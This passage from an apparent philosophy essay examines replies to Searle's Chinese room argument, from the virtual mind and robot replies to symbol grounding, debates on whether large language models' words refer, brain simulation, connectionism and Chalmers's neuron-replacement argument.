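If this is right, we should expect the man not to understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland made this point in 2002. Searle asks what it would be like to carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are sufficient for a mind according to strong AI. But under that theory, those operations would produce *another* mind, and there is no reason why Searle should share its thoughts. Chalmers calls the operator a "demon" who merely makes the steps happen. Tim Maudlin wrote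 in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to discount "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or two minds that exist at the same time but share no thoughts.

### One program, two speakers

Cole, another defender of the virtual mind reply, thinks that Searle's choice of questions hides the second mind. Schank's programs answered questions about what somebody else did in a restaurant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole asks us to imagine ordinary conversation instead, with questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle may have had eggs that morning, while the characters he writes mean that the speaker had rice porridge. His memories and opinions have no effect on what he writes, so if anyone understands the questions, it must be someone else.

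In 1991 Cole added a case in which one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Suppose the Chinese answers describe a childhood in Shanghai and deny any knowledge of Korean, while the Korean answers describe a childhood in Busan and deny any knowledge of Chinese. If there is a mind behind each set of answers, one knows Korean and the other doesn't, so they must be two different minds. They can't both be the operator, since there is only one of him, and they can't both be the whole system for the same reason. Cole concludes that neither mind is the operator or the whole system.

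It is logically possible that one of the speakers is identical with the system and the other is not, but nothing could justify choosing the Chinese speaker over the Korean one. A more serious difficulty is that the answers are evidence of two minds only if they are sincere. A bilingual spy could invent both childhoods and deny knowing Korean whenever she was speaking Chinese. To rule this out, we would have to inspect the program and confirm that the information behind one set of answers never affects the other. A programmer could write such a program, so Cole can repair the example.

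Even the repaired example proves only that if running the program creates understanding, the one who understands is neither the man nor the whole room. It doesn't show that anyone understands. A novelist can write letters from two characters with different memories, and we don't conclude that two extra people exist. The comparison isn't exact, because a novelist decides what her characters say and the man in the room decides nothing. But the rule book might determine every answer without anyone understanding the answers, which is what Searle believes.

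Cole's example does show that the man's testimony is weak evidence about whether anything else understands Chinese. He would truthfully report that he understood neither Chinese nor Korean whether there were two other speakers or none.

### Is the second mind only an interpretation?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad thinks people find a virtual mind in the room because they read one into it. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, Harnad (1990) compares them to someone who projects a meaning onto tea leaves and, when asked to justify it, merely reads more into the leaves. In the debate with Hayes and colleagues, he says "virtual mind" means only a set of symbols that we can systematically interpret as if it had a mind. If we stop distinguishing between having a mind and being interpretable as having one, he argues, we should also stop distinguishing between real fires and simulated ones.

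The tea leaves are a poor comparison, and Harnad himself says why in the same debate. He accepts that a program able to pass the Turing test could support a detailed and consistent interpretation, which a stone could not. A fortune teller can read whatever she likes into tea leaves, but someone questioning the room can't choose its answers. The simulated fire is a better example. It burns nothing, and the virtual mind reply alone doesn't establish whether simulated understanding likewise falls short of the real thing.

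Harnad also restates Searle's argument in a weaker form. If running the right program always produces understanding, then a man who memorised the program might have a second mind in his head, cut off from his own. Harnad finds this so implausible that he rejects the theory, though he admits he hasn't proved it false. Perlis replies that this consequence is just what the theory claims. Computationalists hold that steps involving no understanding can produce a mind at a higher level, so anyone who finds this incredible in the room already disbelieved the theory.

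Perlis underestimates the thought experiment here. Many people who think a computer could understand Chinese have never considered that a sufficiently patient man might create a second person by working through the same program, and they may well become less confident when they do. But Harnad's admission is significant because Searle meant to refute strong AI with a counterexample, and an implausible consequence isn't a counterexample.

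Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, has much the same doubt as Harnad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as finding it very implausible that following an algorithm could produce a "disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't affect the person's own consciousness. "Disembodied" is misleading, because the second mind would depend on the man's brain (and in the original story on his pencil and paper) and would stop thinking when he stopped work.

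Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist, agrees with Perlis that Searle's argument fails, but for a different reason. In his debate with colleagues, he denies that the man is running the program. Unlike a computer, the man reads his instructions and decides whether to obey them, and he can get bored and stop. Hayes compares him to a programmer checking her code with a pencil. Since the man isn't running the program, Hayes thinks his ignorance of Chinese has no bearing on what running a program would do.

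Hayes allows that the rules might become so automatic that the program really ran in the man's head. In that case, he expects something like a split personality, in which the Chinese speaker takes over the man's ears, mouth and attention. He wonders what would happen if someone asked this speaker, in Chinese, what was in its left trouser pocket. The speaker might deny knowing anything about trousers, or the man's hand might go down to check without the man knowing why.

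Perlis answers that computers also interrupt one program to work on another, and we don't conclude that the first program was never running. Block sees no reason why an implementation with a mind of its own shouldn't be a real one. This seems right, since strong AI is attractive partly because it makes no difference what runs the program. If Hayes makes an exception for a careful man with a rule book, he needs to explain why the man's own thoughts matter when the man still carries out every step.

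Almost all of these critics treat the man's own mental properties as irrelevant to whether a computational theory of the mind is true. In *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, Restrepo (2012) argues that those properties are exactly what matters. This argument has some merit, because computationalists want to explain how people understand, and they think that when a person's brain runs the right program, *that person* understands. If a man runs the program and somebody else understands, computationalists need to explain why the two cases differ.

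Computationalists can distinguish between what a person does and what happens in her brain. An English speaker doesn't consult rules for English the way the man consults his book. In their view, her neurons carry out the program, and her mind is the result. The man's mind is not the result of the program for Chinese, because he had a mind before he opened the book.

### An experiment with letters

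In 2005, Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on real people. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which adding or multiplying always gives another member of the set. For example, if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and counting starts again at 0 after 4, then 3 + 4 gives 2. Kaernbach used letters instead of numbers, so people who didn't know about the arithmetic saw only that certain letters went with certain others. The participants started with a table of rules and eventually memorized it, like Searle's man with his rule book. They mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters meant.

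This result agrees with Searle, but it doesn't count against the virtual mind reply, since its supporters also expect the man to report no understanding. Kaernbach therefore also analysed the participants' reaction times, presumably reasoning that a hidden mind that understood the arithmetic would leave some trace in them, because people who know they are adding find some sums easier than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his results as negative.

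The experiment can't settle much about the room. Defenders of the virtual mind reply don't have to believe that a small table of letters or a pocket calculator creates a mind. The reaction times also can't show whether a virtual mind exists. Such a mind would exist because the man was following the rules, so he would take just as long to find the next character whether or not his work was producing a Chinese speaker.

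The systems and virtual mind replies block Searle's inference from "the man doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing here understands Chinese", but they don't show that anything in the room does understand it. Copeland's ball-catchers and Cole's two speakers explain how the man could fail to notice another mind if there were one. To show that there is one, Searle's opponents would have to say what understanding consists in and then show that the running program has it.

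## Would connections to the world give the symbols meaning?

Supporters of the robot reply think the man can't learn what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means because nothing in the room has any contact with hamburgers. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one. The reply's supporters agree with Searle that a computer shut in a room couldn't understand the story, but they think a computer controlling a robot could. The robot would have a television camera, arms and legs, so it could walk into a restaurant, order a hamburger and send it back if it arrived burnt. Searle reports hearing this reply at Yale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its supporters have at various times included Margaret Boden, Daniel Dennett, Stevan Harnad, Georges Rey and Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped create the computational theory of mind.

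### A man in the robot's head

Searle answers by replacing the robot's computer with the man. The man receives more Chinese characters than before, with more rules in English for handling them. He doesn't know that some of the characters come from the robot's camera, or that some of those he hands back drive the motors in its limbs. When a hamburger appears in front of the camera, he looks up the new string of shapes and copies out another, and the robot's arm reaches for the plate. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

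Searle is right that the man doesn't understand the story, but it doesn't follow that the robot doesn't either. The same inference failed against the systems reply. The robot's answers wouldn't be the man's, as in Cole's example of ordinary conversation, and neither would its actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the man wouldn't be guilty of anything if the robot smashed up Tokyo. Rey therefore combined the robot reply with the systems reply in 1986. On this view, the whole robot understands the story, not the man inside it.

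Fodor made a different objection in his 1980 comment on Searle's paper. He agreed that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. He thought a connection running through a man in the robot's head was the wrong kind, and he admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Still, the failure of one kind of connection is no reason to think that every kind would fail.

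This is a fair point about Searle's logic, but the man is a strange example of a bad link. The arm reaches when there is a hamburger on the plate and stays still when there isn't, just as it would if a computer chip replaced the man. If causal connections are what matter, Fodor has to explain what is wrong with one that runs through the man. In 1991 he tried to do so by requiring each symbol to cause the next step directly, with no person in between. Under that requirement, the man isn't running the program at all. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had received and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it. Fodor could have said instead that the link through the man works, and that Searle looked for the resulting beliefs in the wrong place.

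Searle also points out that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. This concession refutes strong AI as he defined it. If the same program would understand in a robot but not in a sealed room, then the program alone doesn't produce understanding. The concession is a much smaller problem for functionalists who don't accept strong AI, because they can count seeing a hamburger and reaching for it among the causal roles that define a mental state. It also doesn't support Searle's further claim that the camera and the arms add nothing. To assess that claim, we need an account of how a state inside a machine could come to mean anything.

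### What would make a state mean "hamburger"?

Some philosophers think symbols can get their meaning from connections inside the system. According to conceptual role theories, a state means "hamburger" because of its connections to other states, such as those for beef, bread and restaurants. Those states have their own connections, forming a network that the Stanford Encyclopedia compares to a mental dictionary. William Rapaport defends a version called "syntactic semantics", in which understanding consists of linking symbols, such as Chinese words, to concepts that are themselves represented by symbols. If he is right, a rich enough network would give a computer meanings even without a camera, and Searle would be wrong that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

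Searle would reply that the man has the whole network on paper. He can trace the character for "hamburger" to the characters for beef and bread, but he learns only which shapes go together. A second difficulty, which doesn't depend on the man, is that two networks can have all the same links even though their words refer to different things. Hilary Putnam showed this with a story about water on a planet called Twin Earth, which can be retold about hamburgers. Suppose the "cows" on Twin Earth look like ours but are unrelated animals with a different chemistry. People there say everything about beef that we say, but their word "beef" refers to the meat of a different animal. The links between words can't account for this difference, so they can't be all there is to meaning.

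Fodor and Fred Dretske both developed causal theories, on which a state's meaning depends partly on its causes outside the system. Roughly, a state means "hamburger" if hamburgers reliably cause it and the system uses it to represent them. A computer in a robot could have such a state, whatever the computer was made of, but Schank's program could not, because no hamburger ever affected it. Searle again objects that the camera only sends the man more symbols. But on a causal theory, nobody inside the robot has to know where the symbols come from for them to have meaning. A photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of Turing even if everyone who looks at it takes him for somebody else and the person who developed the film had never heard of him.

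A state can have too many reliable causes. If a convincing veggie burger triggers the same state in the robot as a hamburger does, then the state seems to mean "hamburger or veggie burger", and the robot was right to be in it. But we would rather say that the robot made a mistake.

Ruth Millikan and Dretske explain a state's meaning by its history, which allows the state to misrepresent what triggers it. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Similarly, a state can mean "hamburger" even when a veggie burger triggers it, if natural selection or learning preserved the state because it helped the system deal with hamburgers.

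Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. This "swampman" walks into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and complains if it is burnt. On Dretske's account, his word "hamburger" means nothing and he has no beliefs about the food, because he has no history of learning or selection. Dretske thought the states of machines would generally be like this, resembling real mental states as counterfeit money resembles real money. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, because we do the adding with their help. But his account seems to allow that a machine could acquire the right history by learning.

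Searle has to reject both verdicts. He wrote that if you can exactly duplicate the causes, you can duplicate the effects, and the swampman's brain has all the causal powers of yours. If those powers produce understanding, the swampman understands the menu as soon as he can read it. Searle would also deny that learning helps a computer understand, since the man in the room could follow rules for revising his rule book after each mistaken order and still not know what he was ordering.

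Dretske's comparison with money does little to answer the swampman objection. A perfect copy of a banknote is worthless because its value depends on who issued it, but a perfect copy of a stomach would digest food as well as the original. Dretske needs a reason to think that meaning depends on origins as value does. The best available reason is that a state's history explains how it can be mistaken, which the causal theory had trouble doing.

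Even a correct theory of meaning might leave understanding unexplained. A photograph of a hamburger is about a hamburger, but it doesn't understand anything. Rey responded in 2002 by describing a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals, and translates natural language to and from its own internal representations. Rey argued that to explain this mind's behaviour, we would have to attribute to it the same states that we attribute to a Chinese speaker.

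Searle would call the meaning in such a machine derived. He distinguishes the original intentionality of a thought, which is about something in its own right, from the derived intentionality of a written sentence, which is about something only because people interpret it. He thinks the states of computers have only the derived kind. But if causal or historical theories are right, a machine's states can be about hamburgers whether or not anyone interprets them, so Searle can't use the distinction to refute those theories. His deeper reason for rejecting them is that he ties original intentionality to consciousness.

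### The Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary

In 1990, Harnad called the problem of getting from symbols to meanings the "symbol grounding problem". The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up the word for "hamburger" and finds the words for "beef" and "bread". When she looks those up, she finds more Chinese words, and she could read the whole dictionary without learning what any of them means. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception.

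The dictionary is a better illustration than the room in one respect. One might suspect that better rules for answering questions would help the man in the room, but the dictionary already contains the definitions, so it is clearer that more of them wouldn't help the learner. But Rapaport would say that a person's concepts are also symbols in her brain, and that she understands a Chinese word once she links it to them. This explains how someone who already has the concept of a hamburger could learn the Chinese word for it, but not how the first concept got its meaning, unless the links among concepts can also give them meaning.

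Harnad's solution was to ground symbols in a robot's ability to pick out and handle the things they stand for. He also doubted that a machine without sensory and motor abilities could pass the Turing test. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought grounding was not enough, because a robot whose symbols were connected to the world might still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

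In 1990, Harnad proposed that grounding could supply the meaning that Searle said was missing. But if understanding also requires feeling, a robot might recognise hamburgers, cook them and discuss them without understanding the word, and no further connection to hamburgers would help. Someone who thinks the robot does understand can accept everything Harnad says about grounding and reject only his claim that understanding requires feeling.

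### The octopus and the bear

Large language models have turned the dictionary problem into a practical one, because the early ones learned from text alone. A language model estimates how likely each next word is, given the words so far. To write an answer, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) explains that the model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, and that words with similar uses tend to lie close together. The point for "hamburger" might therefore be near the one for "sandwich", though the model has never encountered either food.

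In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It does well at small talk. But when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus fails because it has never had any contact with the things the words refer to.

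Searle supposes that the room's answers are perfect and denies that this shows understanding, whereas Bender and Koller's story of the octopus and the bear suggests that a lack of meaning will eventually show in the answers. That suggestion has become much less plausible, because the octopus has read only what two people wrote to each other, while current models learn from vast amounts of text, including advice about bears. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". Sceptics can still hold that such explanations mean nothing to the model, but they need Searle's argument or another argument of principle, because the octopus's failure with the bear no longer supports them.

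According to van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller in 2022 with a conceptual role theory. They argued that we cannot directly perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks, so the meanings of these words must lie largely in their relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. This is convincing for "prime number", since someone who can define it, give examples and prove theorems about it has little left to learn from perception. It is less convincing for "hamburger", because a person who knew only the word's relations to other words would be missing something that anyone who had eaten a hamburger would know.

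### Borrowing a word's reference

Perhaps a model doesn't need its own contact with hamburgers, because the people who wrote its training text had contact with them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this idea with the example of Luke, a student in a logic class. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads one sentence, which falsely states that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. (Kurt Gödel proved it.) If Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

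According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history. They already refer to things, although Bender and Koller treat the text as bare form. People don't have to know a word's history for the word to refer when they use it. For example, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still refers to elms when they say it.

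Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open whether a model belongs to our linguistic community as Luke does, so they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. To make such membership seem possible, they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages controlled by his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is also a human being who wants to leave the chamber, which may be why we are so willing to count him as one of us. His case shows that reference doesn't require sensory contact, but a language model may lack something else that Izzy has.

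Their argument would also give Searle's opponents only limited help, because words can refer to things even when the person producing them doesn't understand them. The characters the man hands out of the room also have a history that connects them, through Chinese speakers, to actual hamburgers. They may well refer to hamburgers, as the words in a Chinese cookbook do, although he understands none of them. Searle accepts that written words have derived intentionality. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish between whether a model's words refer to something and whether the model itself does, and they argue only about the words.

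### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even that the words refer. They argue that a sentence has a meaning on a given occasion only if its speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about.

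Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that borrowing a word also takes an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had allowed that a speaker may need to intend to use a word as her community does, but they thought that this intention could be as undemanding as a child's, and that a model might have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that it can be undemanding. A speaker doesn't have to put it into words, and it is enough that her thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat". But they deny that anything in a language model plays this role.

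Some of their reasons are weak. They say that a model represents the letters "bat" in the same way whether the text is about mammals or baseball. This is true of the first stage of processing, but as Schüle explains, current models then represent a word differently depending on its context, so that "play" in "the children play" differs from "play" in "theatrical play". They also argue that a model is trained only to predict text, so any beliefs it had would be about which pieces of text follow which. But what a process rewards doesn't limit what it produces. Natural selection, for example, rewarded our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet we have beliefs about hamburgers.

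Their stronger argument is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans instead of language. Each input reaches the network as numbers, and nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words. Searle made the same point about the camera. But a brain's nerve impulses don't carry labels either, such as whether they come from a printed page or a plate of food. If a brain can nevertheless form thoughts about hamburgers, the lack of labels can't be what prevents a model from doing so. To find out whether anything in a model functions as an intention, we would have to examine how it produces its answers.

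Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's outputs may get their meaning from the text it learned from, even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a book, for example, is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves what the author wrote, whereas a model produces new sentences. They also imagine a language with the same grammar and patterns of use as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it would be identical to one trained on English and give the same answers, so meaning apparently has no effect on what the model does.

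This is a good objection to Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are sensitive to whether their text is intelligible, but not a good reason to deny that the model's words refer. A child on Twin Earth would grow up with the same dispositions to talk about "beef" as a child here, even though the two children's words refer to different meat. If the test ruled out reference in the model, it would rule it out in the children too.

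### Feedback, images and actions

Most chatbots no longer learn only by predicting text. People also rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that models with this training have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. The claim fits Dretske's account well. If raters prefer true answers about hamburgers to false ones, training may preserve some of the model's internal states because they help it describe hamburgers correctly.

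Schüle disagrees. He thinks the extra training mainly controls a model's output and doesn't significantly change how it represents language, since earlier models showed similar abilities without it. But on a historical theory, two states can be internally alike and still differ in meaning, as yours and the swampman's do, so Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need the training to change the model very much. Their argument depends instead on raters rewarding truth, and raters who can't tell true answers from plausible false ones will reward both.

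Coelho Mollo and Millière also don't claim that such a model understands language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would remove Searle's reason for denying understanding, which is that the symbols in a computer "don't symbolize anything".

Many newer models also take in images and sound, and some can act by running programs or browsing the web. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, because the octopus could only listen to the cable. A model that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world about its use of the words "file" and "delete". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text and has a lasting effect only if developers use it in later training. They know of no test of whether acting this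 way changes how a model represents what its words mean.

A camera would not necessarily give the symbols meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a body nor additional senses are necessary or sufficient for a model's words to refer. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models that process images have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that many of these problems persist in 2026. A model could have a reliable connection to hamburgers but still have trouble distinguishing a hamburger under a napkin from a napkin under a hamburger.

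Searle's answer to the robot reply applies unchanged to these models. The man could receive the images as numbers and the error message about the missing file as a string of shapes, and he would know nothing about hamburgers or files. But a file is a harder case for Searle than a hamburger, because a computer can reach a file without a camera. The commands the man copies out delete the file, and the next string he receives depends on whether the file is gone. If causal theories of meaning are right, this connection is as direct as any a person has with a file.

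## Would a machine that copies the working of the brain understand?

In the brain simulator reply, which Searle reports hearing at Berkeley and MIT, the computer runs a different program. Schank's program used stored information about restaurants. The new one would copy every neuron firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the hamburger story and answers questions about it. Supporters of the reply argue that if the computer goes through the same pattern of signals as her brain, we can't deny that it understands the story without also denying that she does.

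Searle thinks this reply is odd coming from a supporter of strong AI. Strong AI was attractive because it treated the mind as the brain's program, which psychologists could study without knowing anything about neurons. His complaint about the change in research strategy is fair, but it doesn't answer the reply. Strong AI holds that some program is sufficient for understanding, and a program that copies neurons is still a program.

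### Water pipes

In his main answer, Searle imagines the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up in his English rule book which valves to open and close. After he has made the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone suggests that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle replies that the man could memorise the layout and do all the firings in his imagination.

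The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's case no longer rests only on what the man fails to understand. In the original room, the man did the work that was supposed to amount to understanding, so his failure to understand Chinese seemed relevant. But nobody would expect him to learn Chinese by turning valves, any more than a surgeon would learn it by stimulating a Chinese speaker's neurons with an electrode. Searle now relies on our sense that waterworks can't understand anything, much as Leibniz relied on our sense that the parts of a mill can't perceive. Ray Kurzweil argues that the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that people don't understand either, since a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

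Searle justifies his verdict by saying that the simulation copies only the "formal structure" of the firings and leaves out the brain's causal properties, including its ability to produce mental states. But the pipes have causal properties too, since opening one valve changes the flow of water elsewhere. They do lack the chemistry of neurons, and Searle takes the example to show that this chemistry matters. However, the example supports this only for someone who already agrees that the pipes don't understand Chinese.

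In the combination reply, the simulated brain goes inside a robot that behaves just like a person, and we consider the robot as a whole. Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to say this robot understood if we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would change our minds once we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour, because we could then explain the behaviour without supposing that it understood anything. But a complete account of a woman's neurons might also explain her movements without mentioning understanding, and we wouldn't conclude that she understood nothing.

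Searle treats animals differently from robots. He says we credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because they are made of stuff like ours. Only the second reason separates them from robots, so he still has to explain why the stuff matters.

### Networks and the gym

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland defended a related view in a 1990 exchange with Searle in *Scientific American*. They agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought this was because it uses the wrong kind of computation. In their view, the brain transforms vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, rather than following rules for handling symbols.

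Suppose two cells in the eye fire at rates of 3 and 1, and both connect to a third cell. If the first connection doubles the signal and the second subtracts it, the third cell fires at a rate of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A real brain does this with enormous numbers of cells at once, turning a long list of firing rates in one layer into another long list in the next. Learning changes the strengths of the connections. No cell looks up a rule about hamburgers, and no single cell has to stand for one. Computer models that work like this are called connectionist networks.

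Searle answered by imagining a gym full of people who don't know Chinese, each doing the work of one unit in a network modeled on the brain. They pass numbers to one another until the right Chinese answer emerges, and none of them knows what it means. Jack Copeland objected that this doesn't show that the gym as a whole fails to understand, and he thought the mistake of inferring that it does was "even more glaring" here than in the original room. The Churchlands made the same point about their own brains, which understand English although no neuron in them does.

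The objection is right, but the Churchlands can't dismiss the original room as easily as they suggest. One man could do all the multiplication and addition, one unit at a time, and write down the results. Connectionist networks usually run as programs on ordinary computers. So if the Churchlands think a network could understand Chinese even when it runs as a program, they must also accept that something could understand Chinese in a room where a man does sums. To avoid this, they would have to hold that a network understands only if its parts work in parallel. But strong AI would then be false, since the same program could run with or without understanding.

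Copeland also denies that if the brain is a connectionist network, it follows that a gym full of people could simulate it. The brain might do things that no step-by-step procedure can copy exactly. That would be a good reason to reject the gym as a model of the brain, but it wouldn't help strong AI, which requires the brain's understanding to come from something a program can do.

The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar position to the Churchlands in his book *Microcognition*. He accepted that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, because it lacks the "variable and flexible substructures" that he thought were important in brains. Clark proposed "microfunctionalism", which defines mental states by the causal roles of very small parts, such as the units in a neural network. Thousands of small interacting states might together amount to understanding what a bill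 is, even if a state that plays the role of "expecting the bill" in a script involves no understanding.

This explains how functionalism could be true even though Schank's program understands nothing. But the water pipes could copy the brain's small parts as well as its large ones, and Clark needs a reason to believe that they would then understand. The best-known attempt to give one starts with a working brain and changes what it is made of.

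### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

In his 1980 comment on Searle's paper, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of your brain with computer chips, one after another. Each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces, so you go on talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn suggested that if Searle is right, "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", which he thought was absurd.

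The Stanford Encyclopedia connects the example to the Chinese room. A patient loses a neuron to disease, and surgeons replace it with an artificial one that works by remote control. When neighbouring cells stimulate it, a light goes on in a distant room. Searle, who is in the room, follows a program and works switches that make the artificial neuron release the right chemicals. The rest of the patient's brain carries on as usual. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more cells. Nobody outside notices any difference, and it is hard to say when the patient would.

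Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, turned examples like these into an argument about conscious experience. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which any two systems whose functional organisation is the same in enough detail have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts (neurons, for example, in a brain), the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. The principle is meant to hold under our laws of nature, so he can allow that a silicon copy of you without experience is conceivable.

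Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a copy of him made of silicon chips has no experience. Surgeons could turn him into this copy by replacing one neuron at a time. When they begin, he has a headache and is watching a basketball game, with shouting fans and brightly coloured uniforms. By the end he must have lost all his experiences, so they either vanish suddenly at some point or fade.

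If the experiences vanish suddenly, replacing a single cell could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the cell back could switch it on again. If they fade, there is someone at a halfway stage, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, and has a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But his brain has the same organisation as before, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the pain. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to them.

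The argument needs four premises:

1. A chip could do everything a neuron does that makes a difference to the rest of the brain.
2. If a person's functional organisation stays the same, so do her judgements about her experience.
3. Replacing a single cell wouldn't make a rich experience disappear.
4. A rational person who is paying attention isn't badly wrong about her own experience.

Chalmers's second thought experiment relies more heavily on the fourth premise. Suppose he sees a red apple, while his silicon copy sees the same apple as blue. If surgeons replace his brain a tenth at a time, at least one replacement must change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. Two systems that differ in only a tenth of their parts would then have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines having the silicon version of that tenth in his head as a backup,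 with a switch between it and his own neurons. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple he is staring at changes colour for him. But his organisation hasn't changed, so he doesn't notice.

### How Searle can resist

Searle discussed replacing neurons with chips in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, and his answer amounts to denying the second premise. He imagines a patient who is going blind as the chips are put in. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." The patient is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says.

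Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the patient's head for the new thought to be. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in a person happily describing a red object. The chips could produce the patient's horror only if silicon could support thoughts, which Searle would not want to accept. Chalmers seems right, because although Searle could insist that the same activity in the same neurons becomes a different thought when the neighbouring cells are silicon, he has given no reason to believe this.

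The first premise is weaker. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes several reasons to doubt that a chip could replace a neuron. Some come from the philosopher Rosa Cao. One of her examples is nitric oxide, which brain cells use as a signal. It passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along a fixed connection, so artificial cells would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Seth also cites a study that found that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A silicon chip wouldn't need this protection, so it isn't clear which firings it should copy. If the chips changed how the brain worked, the patient's behaviour might change, and it would be no surprise if his experience changed too.

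Chalmers's answer is that if silicon can't reproduce the organisation of a brain, there is no silicon copy and his principle doesn't apply. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could even be true if only neurons and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. This protects the principle but makes it much less useful against Searle, because anyone who wants to conclude that a computer could have a mind must also show that a computer could have the right organisation.

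Block has challenged the fourth premise. According to Seth, Block thinks the argument begs the question, because someone who believes that experience depends on biology will expect it to change as the neurons are replaced. The patient also might not notice, since experience can change without the person being aware of the change. People miss surprisingly large changes in what they see, but usually while their attention is elsewhere. It is harder to accept that Chalmers would miss the change in his example, because he is staring at the apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. Chalmers sets aside patients who are blind and insist that they can see, because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

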